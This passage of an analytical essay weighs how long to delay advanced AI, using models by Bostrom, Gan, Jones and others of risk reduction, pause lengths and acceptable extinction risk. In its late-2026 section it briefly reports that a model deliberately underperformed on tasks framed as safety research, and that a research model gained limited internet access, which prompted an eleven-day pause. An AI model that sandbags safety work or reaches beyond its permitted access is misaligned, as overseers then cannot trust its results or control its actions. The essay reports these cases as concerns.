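| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 120% | 13.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 29% | 10.5% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 5% | 8.1% |
| 2d | No end | 2% | 2% | 6.6% after ten years |

The first 3.6 months remove about six percentage points of risk, slightly more than the next six years do. In Bostrom's scenarios, safety work removes 5 or 10% of the risk each year before AGI, a period he calls Phase 1.

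Bostrom then calculates how long a pause would be best for people alive today, who may die or miss out on benefits while they wait. If AGI were ready now, with the rates in the table, the best choice would be no pause for a risk of 1%, 3.6 months for 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when a phase ends and progress suddenly slows, so the lengths are only as reliable as his guesses about the phases, which he presents as an illustration. If the death rate doubled once AGI was possible, perhaps because of new weapons, the best pause for a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

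His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to slow down before launching it widely. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20%, and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until AGI arrives. If people could choose the speed of development freely, the best plan in the model would be to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. By his rates, that launch would carry a risk of 10.5%, compared with 8.2% if they took the full five years and then paused for 3.6 months.

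Following the "swift" half of the advice means accepting about two extra percentage points of catastrophe risk to have AGI four years sooner. That may be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise die in those four years, but on the impersonal view it isn't, unless waiting brings some other large danger. The "slow" half is easier to accept on either view, because the delay comes when safety work achieves the most.

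The plan also depends on the pause happening. If competition forced an immediate launch, the risk would be 20% after the rush and 11.8% after five slower years. Bostrom acknowledges that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is a few months. For someone who starts from a risk of 80%, the best plan in the same scenario is to take the full five years and then pause for three more.

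### Using the time to test

Extra time can also show developers how dangerous a system is. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk when AGI first becomes available is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, and nobody knows which. Developers run a test whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

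Even these crude tests are informative. At the fastest rate of progress, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower that average to 24%, and a failure would raise it to 64%.

Bostrom compares the best fixed pause with the best policy that responds to test results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results justify launching early. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 4%. He says the gains are small partly because he assumed the tests were infrequent and insensitive.

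Safety tests help only if developers can act on the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much current safety research, such as checking models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, assumes that someone can stop development if the results are bad. In a race, a company may learn that its next model is unsafe and release it anyway. The ability to stop therefore raises *r* even in years when nobody uses it.

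### What a regulator can promise

Gan studies a regulator that must set rules without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly danger from AI stays under a set level and that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late. The limit is 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

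The model covers the same period as the AI Futures Project's 75% estimate, which lasts 18 months at full speed. A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. At full speed, safety gets 5%. In simplified form, the monthly danger at any moment is

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × exp(−*S*)

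where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge built up so far. Both parts of the danger grow as models become more capable.

In Gan's main scenario, the ceiling on risk is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety work has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety and research is as productive as Gan's central estimate. The safety work therefore takes at least about 17 months, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as that estimate, no plan can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

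Gan also describes a plan that does keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the central estimate. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then repeats the development it would have done at full speed. Because computing power has quadrupled, development now needs only an eighth of it, and the company can devote the rest to safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the central estimate could choose a plan with 7.5 months of pure safety research, which would reduce the loss to 4.1%.

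Gan's results also show that the safety gained from extra time depends heavily on how the time is used. In every row of this table except the first, development finishes 12 months late and the productivity of safety research is set at its central value.

| What the company does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, no delay | 75% |
| Pauses for a year and keeps 5% of computing power on safety | 40% |
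| Pauses for a year and moves its other research computing to safety | 15% |
| Puts everything into safety for a year, then returns to 5% | 9% |
| Puts everything into safety for a year, then all spare computing power | 2% |

With the same one-year delay, the remaining risk ranges from 2% to 40%. This supports the suspicion that much of the gap between Greenblatt's Plans A and E comes from differences in effort.

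The central estimate is a judgment. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and Gan assumes that such rules work like a year's pause. That amounts to an *r* of 63%, well above what Greenblatt's figures imply. Gan says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates and that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The thresholds of 57% and 69% do not depend on the starting risk of 75%, as long as the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion if the starting risk is lower.

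Other assumptions also favor delay: that the company obeys the rules, that regulators can measure the danger, and that what researchers learn from early models protects equally well against later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the plan would need productivity above the central estimate. If safety research achieved nothing, restricting the computing power for capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and making companies do their research with older models would raise it by 17.

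Gan and Bostrom seem to disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time is at the beginning, when the current model is still fairly safe to run and nearly all the danger lies ahead. By month 16, a pause of the usual kind does more harm than good. But that scenario assumes that safety research never becomes more productive. If its productivity tripled over the period and half of early knowledge faded, the best time for a year-long pause would be around month 9. Even then, choosing the best time would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%, so whether a pause happens at all matters much more than when.

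The table collects the values of *r* that these judgments imply.

| Source | Circumstances | *r* per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Years before AGI | 5 to 11% |
| Greenblatt | Ten years under Plan A, including the effect of greater effort | 24% |
| Gan | A year's pause once AI automates software engineering | 63% |
| Bostrom | First 3.6 months with an AGI system ready | 120% |

The high values all apply to short periods when AI can do much of the safety research. For a delay in the years before that, a value of roughly 5 to 20% is easier to defend.

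### Safety work in late 2026

Recent reports from AI companies give some idea of whether the high values are realistic. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

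This makes a burst of AI-assisted safety research more plausible than it was a year ago. But the same agents also speed up work on capabilities, so this doesn't show that delay has become more valuable. If AI doubled the pace of both, safety researchers would get twice as much done per year, but each generation of models would last half as long, so developers would know no more about each new model when it arrived. A slowdown helps if it lets companies use the agents for safety while holding capabilities back. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse on some tasks when researchers presented them as safety work.

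Progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has been uneven. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains that Anthropic's team is shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

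If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, it would grow 32-fold in 18 months. Tools that researchers develop on today's models would then have to work on very different ones. Gan's plan assumes they will, and is weaker if they don't. Slower development would help by making the models at the end of the 18 months more like those at the beginning.

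### Delays that people have proposed or tried

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By Bostrom's reasoning, such tools would be most useful once an AGI system is ready, because a pause would improve safety most at that point.

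In the essay behind his September call for a slowdown (cited by Gan), Dario Amodei argued that slowing down could buy a year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI simultaneously published an account of how AI speeds up its research.

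According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The table shows how many percentage points each delay would remove from a risk of 20%. The last column uses Bostrom's phases and assumes that the delay begins when an AGI system is ready.

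| Delay | *r* = 10% | *r* = 50% | Bostrom's phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's pause) | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 60 days (Amodei, lower figure) | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 90 days (Amodei, upper figure) | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Two years | 3.6 | 12.6 | 9.9 |

Each of Amodei's waits is short compared with the 1.3-year delay that is best in Bostrom's model for a risk of 20%, and very short compared with Plan A. But if four much stronger models came before transformative AI, their waits would total 8 to 12 months, close to the year that Gan's regulator can accept. The waits would also give researchers time with each new model, which answers the objection that safety work needs frontier systems. A wait this short is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban, so it would add very little to the chance of a long stagnation.

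OpenAI's eleven-day pause shows a limitation of using a steady rate. Eleven days of general research would hardly change the risk, but the company was dealing with a particular fault. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. If those measures prevent a serious escape, the pause achieved far more than the table's estimate. A second pause of the same length would achieve much less if there were no such fault to fix.

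## How much AI risk higher incomes and longer lives could justify

Even a long delay leaves some risk, so people eventually have to decide how much to accept in return for what AI offers. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) weighs higher consumption and longer lives against the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones is also the economist whose equation predicts that growth will fade as ideas get harder to find.

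### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, society can switch on an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society chooses in advance how many years to run it. When society switches the AI off, growth stops and people keep the level of consumption they have reached.

One more year of AI raises consumption by the growth rate, *g*. It also adds a probability δ of losing everything. If a year of life is worth *v* years of consumption, the extra risk costs δ × *v*, so society should keep the AI running until

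*v* = *g* ÷ δ

In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, *g* ÷ δ is 10, and the AI is worth running until *v* rises to 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5. *v* is already higher than that, so society should never start running the AI. At this growth rate, starting is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%.

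*v* rises with income for the same reason that societies in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model spend more on safety as they grow richer. How fast it rises depends on that model's parameter γ, which economists also call risk aversion. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1 (log utility), by three quarters if γ is 2 and by seven eighths if γ is 3. The table gives Jones's results for a 1% yearly risk.

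| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In Jones's model with log utility, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking to become 55 times richer. That result is fragile, because raising the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 40 years to zero. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

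The risk people would accept also depends on their income. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the US average. By Jones's formula, that person would want to start the AI even at a 2% yearly risk, and to stop it once their consumption reached 86% of today's US average. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones suggests that poorer countries may therefore accept more risk than rich ones. He adds that the entrepreneurs building AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person, who would share the consequences.

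### What infinite income is worth

In Jones's second model, society either launches AI and faces the whole risk of extinction at once, or permanently does without it. The risk cutoff is the highest risk at which launching is still better. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Jones discounts future welfare so that, without AI, the whole future counts as much as 50 years at today's population.

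| Risk aversion (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is almost exactly the cutoff for 10% growth and a γ of 2. Jones gave a lower cutoff in the October 2025 lecture, 2% or less whether γ is 2 or 3, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

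Even infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2 or 3, because the utility of a year of life (how good it is for the person living it) then has an upper limit in Jones's model. If γ is 2, it equals 7 − 1 ÷ *c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. A year today has a utility of 6, a year with 50 times the consumption has 6.98, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would raise it to almost 6.9 within a century anyway, so AI mostly makes people rich sooner.

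Log utility has no such ceiling. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds the same dividing line in a separate model. In that model, a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. This preference reverses only if utility is unbounded.

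The right value of γ probably lies between the values in the first two rows of Jones's table. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts measured values at around 1.5, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for AI that brings 10% growth. But economists estimate γ from choices people make at present-day incomes, so their estimates may be a poor guide to how people would value becoming 50 times richer. Philip Trammell has also argued that the ceiling can rise, because an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If new products keep raising the ceiling, rapid innovation and avoiding stagnation are both worth more than the table implies.

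The ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer lives, because they add years instead of making each year slightly better. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the discounted value of the future from 50 years to about 67. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years leaves an expected value of about 50, so the health benefit alone justifies a risk of up to about 25%, even if extra consumption adds little value.

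That figure depends on an assumption that favors AI. Jones keeps the death rate at 1% forever in the world without AI, as if medicine would stop improving while the rest of the economy kept growing. If ordinary research lowered the death rate to 0.75%, the cutoff for a γ of 2 would fall from 29% to about 18%.

### If the alternative is stagnation

Jones compares AI only with 2% growth in this model, but his formula also works for an economy that stagnates. With a γ of 2 and no change in the death rate, the value of the future is

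7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + growth rate)

The first term is what the future would be worth if consumption were infinite from the start, and the second subtracts the shortfall. With AI and 10% growth, the value is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Without AI, it is 350 − 25 = 325 if consumption grows by 2%, and 350 − 50 = 300 if consumption never grows again. The cutoff is the share of the 341.7 that society would lose by forgoing AI. For 2% growth, that is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%, as in Jones's table. For stagnation, it is 1 − 300 ÷ 341.7, or 12.2%.

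The same calculation gives the other cutoffs below. The middle column assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year for 50 years and then permanently stops growing.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 2% growth without AI | Stagnation in 50 years | Stagnation from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 38% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.1% | 7% |

Immediate, permanent stagnation more than doubles the acceptable risk for a γ of 2 and almost quadruples it for a γ of 3. This supports the accelerationists, but the increase is this large only if stagnation is certain and immediate. If the chance of stagnation is 25 to 52%, as the 2022 forecasts imply, the acceptable risk for a γ of 2 would be about 7 to 9%, even if stagnation began today. Certain stagnation beginning in 50 years would raise the acceptable risk by only one percentage point, because Jones's discounting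 gives little weight to the years after that and people would already be almost three times richer.

In this model, health benefits change the cutoff much more than stagnation does, so curing disease is a stronger argument for faster AI development than escaping stagnation. If AI halves the death rate and γ is 2, assuming that stagnation starts today raises the cutoff from 29% to about 34%.

Stagnation is harmful in this model only because it lowers consumption, since the model has no background risk. Suppose there were a background risk of 0.1% a year and AI would remove it. With a γ of 2, the cutoff under immediate stagnation would rise from 12% to about 16%. But the cutoff with 2% growth would also rise, from 4.9% to 9.6%, unless that growth made the world safer.

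### Growth outside AI and the option to wait

Jones's first model already assumes a kind of stagnation, since growth stops whenever the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, replaces this with 2% growth and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. With AI growth of 10%, a 1% yearly risk and a γ of about 1, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At higher risk aversion, running the AI is no longer worthwhile at all. Spreading the risk accounts for some of the difference, but the result fits the calculation above, in which a society that expects to keep growing has less reason to take the risk.

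The effect is much smaller if AI brings 30% growth. A few years of growth that fast make people so rich that another 2% a year afterwards adds little.

Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until its risk can fall no further before comparing the remaining risk with a cutoff. Houlden studies this by adding pauses to the model. The first pause lasts six months and lowers the yearly risk of running the AI from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, equivalent to an *r* of about 10% or 21% a year. With AI growth of 30%, this pause raises welfare only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The biggest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the pause slightly lowers welfare because it postpones the benefits of growth.

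Houlden then looks for the best length of pause when the yearly risk keeps falling throughout the pause. The original results include a 5-year pause, which cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause, which cuts it to 0.27%. They also seemed to show that more risk-averse societies should not pause at all, which is odd because those societies gain least from getting rich early.

In August 2025 Houlden reported a mistake in the code, which had stopped at pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones without finding the best pause overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in two more cases, probably those with a γ of 2 and 3. A rough calculation with Jones's utility function supports the correction. With a γ of 2, a discount rate of 2% and a yearly risk that falls by about 20% for each year of waiting, a 15-year pause makes the future worth about 2%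 more than starting at once.

Bounded utility therefore lowers the risk worth taking for higher consumption, and it also lowers the cost of waiting for that consumption.

### Paying for safety

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will arrive and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. US agencies value an average life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

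How much to spend then depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for those ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. By comparison, the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

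These figures give no weight to future generations. If Jones adds as many future people as are alive today, the best share rises to 29.5%. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, so governments don't need to appeal to the distant future.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. If the risk without any spending were 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, the best share would be zero.

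An accelerationist could accept all of this and propose large safety budgets instead of delay. That would be a better position than opposing both, but more time before the danger lowers both the annual cost of the best policy and the risk that remains. With five years, the best policy costs 16.9% of GDP a year and leaves a risk of 0.78%, while with twenty years it costs 10.2% a year and leaves a risk of 0.62%. AI companies have too little reason to spend this much on their own, because most of the people they put at risk are outside the companies. In the 2025 lecture, Jones raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research and said that $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US GDP, would be easy to justify.

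### Two opposite effects of the discount rate

In Jones's one-time choice, giving more weight to the distant future makes people more cautious about extinction only if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. The table gives his cutoffs for AI that brings infinite consumption.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Death rate unchanged, usual discounting | Death rate unchanged, less discounting | Death rate halved, usual discounting | Death rate halved, less discounting |
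|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

If the death rate stays the same, discounting the future less lowers the cutoff, because extinction then destroys more value and ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. The cutoff approaches zero as discounting disappears.

A lower death rate has the opposite effect because of how Jones adds up welfare. He discounts the future at a rate equal to the preference for the present, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. In the columns with less discounting, this rate is 0.55% a year without AI, which makes the future worth 182 years of present life. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 0.05%, which makes the future worth 2,000 years. By this arithmetic, a one-in-ten chance of 2,000 years is worth 200 years, which is more than the 182 given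 up for it.

Most of those 2,000 years belong to additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He also tries a version in which the same number of people are born every year and future welfare counts in full. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population only once, and the cutoff is 50%, which is still very high but well below 91%. The difference comes entirely from assumptions about population growth.

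Permanent stagnation without AI raises the cutoff for people who barely discount the future. If γ is 2 and consumption never grows again without AI, every future year has a utility of 6, compared with 7 under infinite consumption. Stagnation then loses one seventh of the total at any discount rate, so the cutoff stays at about 14% instead of falling toward zero.

The cutoff falls again if the stagnation ends. Suppose consumption stays flat for 500 years and then grows by 2% a year. The cutoff is 13.6% if the whole future is discounted at 0.55% a year, but only 0.8% at 0.01%, because at the lower rate most of the value that extinction would destroy comes after the recovery. So for someone who cares about the very long run, whether humanity can recover from stagnation, as the prioritizers claim, matters more than how poor people would be in the meantime.

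### Extinction as the sum of individual deaths

Jones's calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, because both give each person a 10% chance of dying. This is why longer lives can justify so much risk. In his lecture, Jones said that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, and that only the total risk matters.

He also acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and that this could justify lower cutoffs. Part of their reason holds even if all lives count equally. In Jones's second model, births are proportional to the number of people alive, so a plague that killed a tenth of humanity would leave every later generation a tenth smaller. Real populations can recover from such a loss, as Europe's did after the Black Death, but not from extinction. The model therefore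 exaggerates the long-term damage of ordinary deaths compared with extinction, which makes it overstate how much extinction risk longer lives could justify.

Adding up lives also has consequences that few people would accept. In the version with a constant number of births, doubling the number of births would justify the same 50% risk of extinction as doubling the length of life. Houlden points out that someone who maximizes expected welfare should accept a fifty-fifty gamble between extinction and slightly more than double the present total. They should then accept the same gamble every time someone offers it, although enough repetitions make extinction practically certain.

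harsimony tries to fix this by making each additional person count for less as the population grows. In a version where AI raises population growth from 1 to 2% a year, the cutoff is 52% if everyone counts equally. It falls to 36% if welfare depends on the logarithm of population and to 8% under stronger risk aversion. In that last version extra people add almost nothing, and the cutoff is close to the 7.1% that Jones found for infinite consumption alone.

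The objection is weak on the person-affecting view. Someone with that view can reasonably treat death from AI like death from cancer and accept risk cutoffs of 25% or more if AI really would double life expectancy. On the impersonal view, Jones's baseline figures allow far too much risk because they value the entire human future at 50 years.

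## Existing people or all future generations

Nick Bostrom's conclusions about the ethics of delay depend on whom he counts. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" counts everyone who might ever live and concludes that safety matters far more than speed. His 2026 paper comparing AI to risky surgery counts only people alive today and mostly favors launching within a few years.

### Astronomical waste

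The 2003 paper begins with a seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. Stars burn energy that a spacefaring civilization could use to support people. If ten billion people could live around each of the roughly ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling them would prevent about a hundred trillion possible lives.

Yet the paper concludes that a utilitarian should hardly care about delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically cause a delay of only years or decades. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk would lose as much value, on average, as ten million years of delay. Even a tiny gain in safety would therefore justify waiting for centuries. *Astronomical waste*, a forum reference entry, notes that writers now often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although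 Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

The paper also noted that the conclusion could change if only existing people count. They will die within decades, so they benefit from a technology only if it arrives before then.

### The 97% threshold

Bostrom develops that second case in the 2026 paper. He puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at 40 years. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people would live another (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 97%.

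The cutoff depends on how much life AI would add. If it added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. If a successful launch had a one-in-ten chance of curing ageing and otherwise changed nothing, the cutoff would be 77%.

The result shows that launching now is better than never launching, but waiting could be better still. At a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, an immediate launch passes the test easily, yet Bostrom finds that existing people would do better to wait 9.4 years.

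The threshold also depends only on average lifespan. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He adds in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years would then just meet the threshold, because the average would be 42 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, so something besides the average must matter even when considering only existing people.

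Death is also the worst outcome in the calculation. Several participants in the forum discussion of the paper thought a partly successful launch could be worse, for example if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude.

### Two formulas for the best delay

To find the best launch date, Bostrom uses the same falling risk as before, *p* = *p*₀ × exp(−*rt*). He writes *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before launch, which is 2.5% for a life expectancy of 40 years, and *m*₁ for the rate after a successful launch.

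Suppose people could launch now but consider waiting one more year. The wait cuts the AI risk by about *r* × *p*. But a share *m*₀ of them die during the year, and each of those people loses a 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. The extra year before launch has some value too, since people live through it even if the launch then fails. As a share of a 1,400-year life, that year is worth *m*₁. The best time to launch is when the gains and losses balance:

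*r* × *p* = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Solving for time gives Bostrom's formula for the best delay:

*t*\* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the answer is negative, people should launch at once.

The 2026 paper leaves the impersonal view for later work, but the same reasoning applies with two changes. What matters during the wait is whether humanity survives, so the background risk *h* replaces the individual death rate *m*₀. And one year before launch is a negligible part of a future that might last millions of years, so *m*₁ drops out. If a successful AI would also end the background risk, the balance becomes *r* × *p* = *h* × (1 − *p*), and the best delay is

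*t*\* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*) ÷ *h*]

This is a special case of Binder's 2021 model, in which humanity should wait as long as each year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch proportionally more than background risk lowers it.

If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 10.5% and Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 8 months. For the same risk, the impersonal formula gives 29 years with a background risk of 0.1% a year. The table shows what each delay would mean on both views.

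| Delay | AI risk at launch | Average remaining life of existing people | Humanity's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 80% |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 years | 81% |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 1,094 years | 88% |
| 11 years | 6.3% | 1,006 years | 93% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 692 years | 96% |

The two views differ less than their best dates suggest. A five-year delay reduces existing people's life expectancy by only about 2% and raises humanity's chance of survival by almost 8 percentage points. Waiting from the eleventh year to the twenty-ninth is a much worse tradeoff, because it removes almost a third of their remaining life expectancy and adds another 4 points to the chance of survival. Someone unsure which view is right could reasonably choose a delay of 5 to 10 years.

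Even the 8-month delay assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, a simplification that favors haste. That rate implies about 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 62 million, or roughly 0.76% of the population, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With a rate of 0.76%, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of 11 years. This is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but the best delay would still be several years.

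The best delay on the impersonal view depends just as heavily on *h*. It is 62 years if the background risk is 0.003% a year and 8 years if it is 1%. The risk of long stagnation can also raise *h*. If a permanent ban on AI would be as bad as extinction, any yearly chance that a delay becomes permanent adds to *h*. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, an added 0.5% chance of a permanent delay would cut the best delay from 29 years to 12.

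Binder noticed that, in this model, publishing a new safety technique could make the world less safe. A government that fears destruction in a war will count that danger as well as human extinction, so its *h* is higher. With an *h* of 1%, it would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk was below 1%. A new technique could lower the risk just enough for the government to go ahead.

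### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

In Bostrom's 8-month case, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life count for much less while the danger of dying at launch still counts almost in full. The effect is much larger when the risk is high and falls slowly. For an 80% risk that falls by 1% a year, the same discount rate lengthens the best delay from 14 years to 76.

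If life after launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice in the original case is to launch at once. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises the best delay to 1.1 years. A big enough improvement in quality of life reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

However, accelerationists add little to the case for launching AI today by describing ever greater benefits from it. Once life after launch is far better than life now, people mainly want to reach it alive, and a safer launch helps them do that. With a 3% discount rate and a risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 34%.

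The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom argues that a policy giving priority to the worst off should therefore favor an earlier date, though he doesn't calculate how much earlier. People in poor countries have a lower remaining life expectancy on average, even though their populations are younger.

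The best launch date would be much later if years of life beyond about seventy added little value. Someone might hold that they add little because an old person has already had a full life and the young have more to lose. Bostrom rejects this view because people may tire of life in old age only when they are ill and lonely, and AI is supposed to restore their health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it leaves open whether the nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as the thirtieth.

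### Objections to counting only existing people

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the forum discussion that a count of healthy years leaves out things ordinary people want, including happy lives for their children, the survival of the world, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concerns for family roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may prefer an earlier one for hers. He added that AI might make the world easier to understand, since most people already live among devices and institutions they don't understand. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

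His answer about families covers only relatives who are already alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that the analysis gives no weight to his own concern for future generations. Even a modest concern for them changes the result a great deal. One participant in the forum discussion asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. In the worked example, the wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years.

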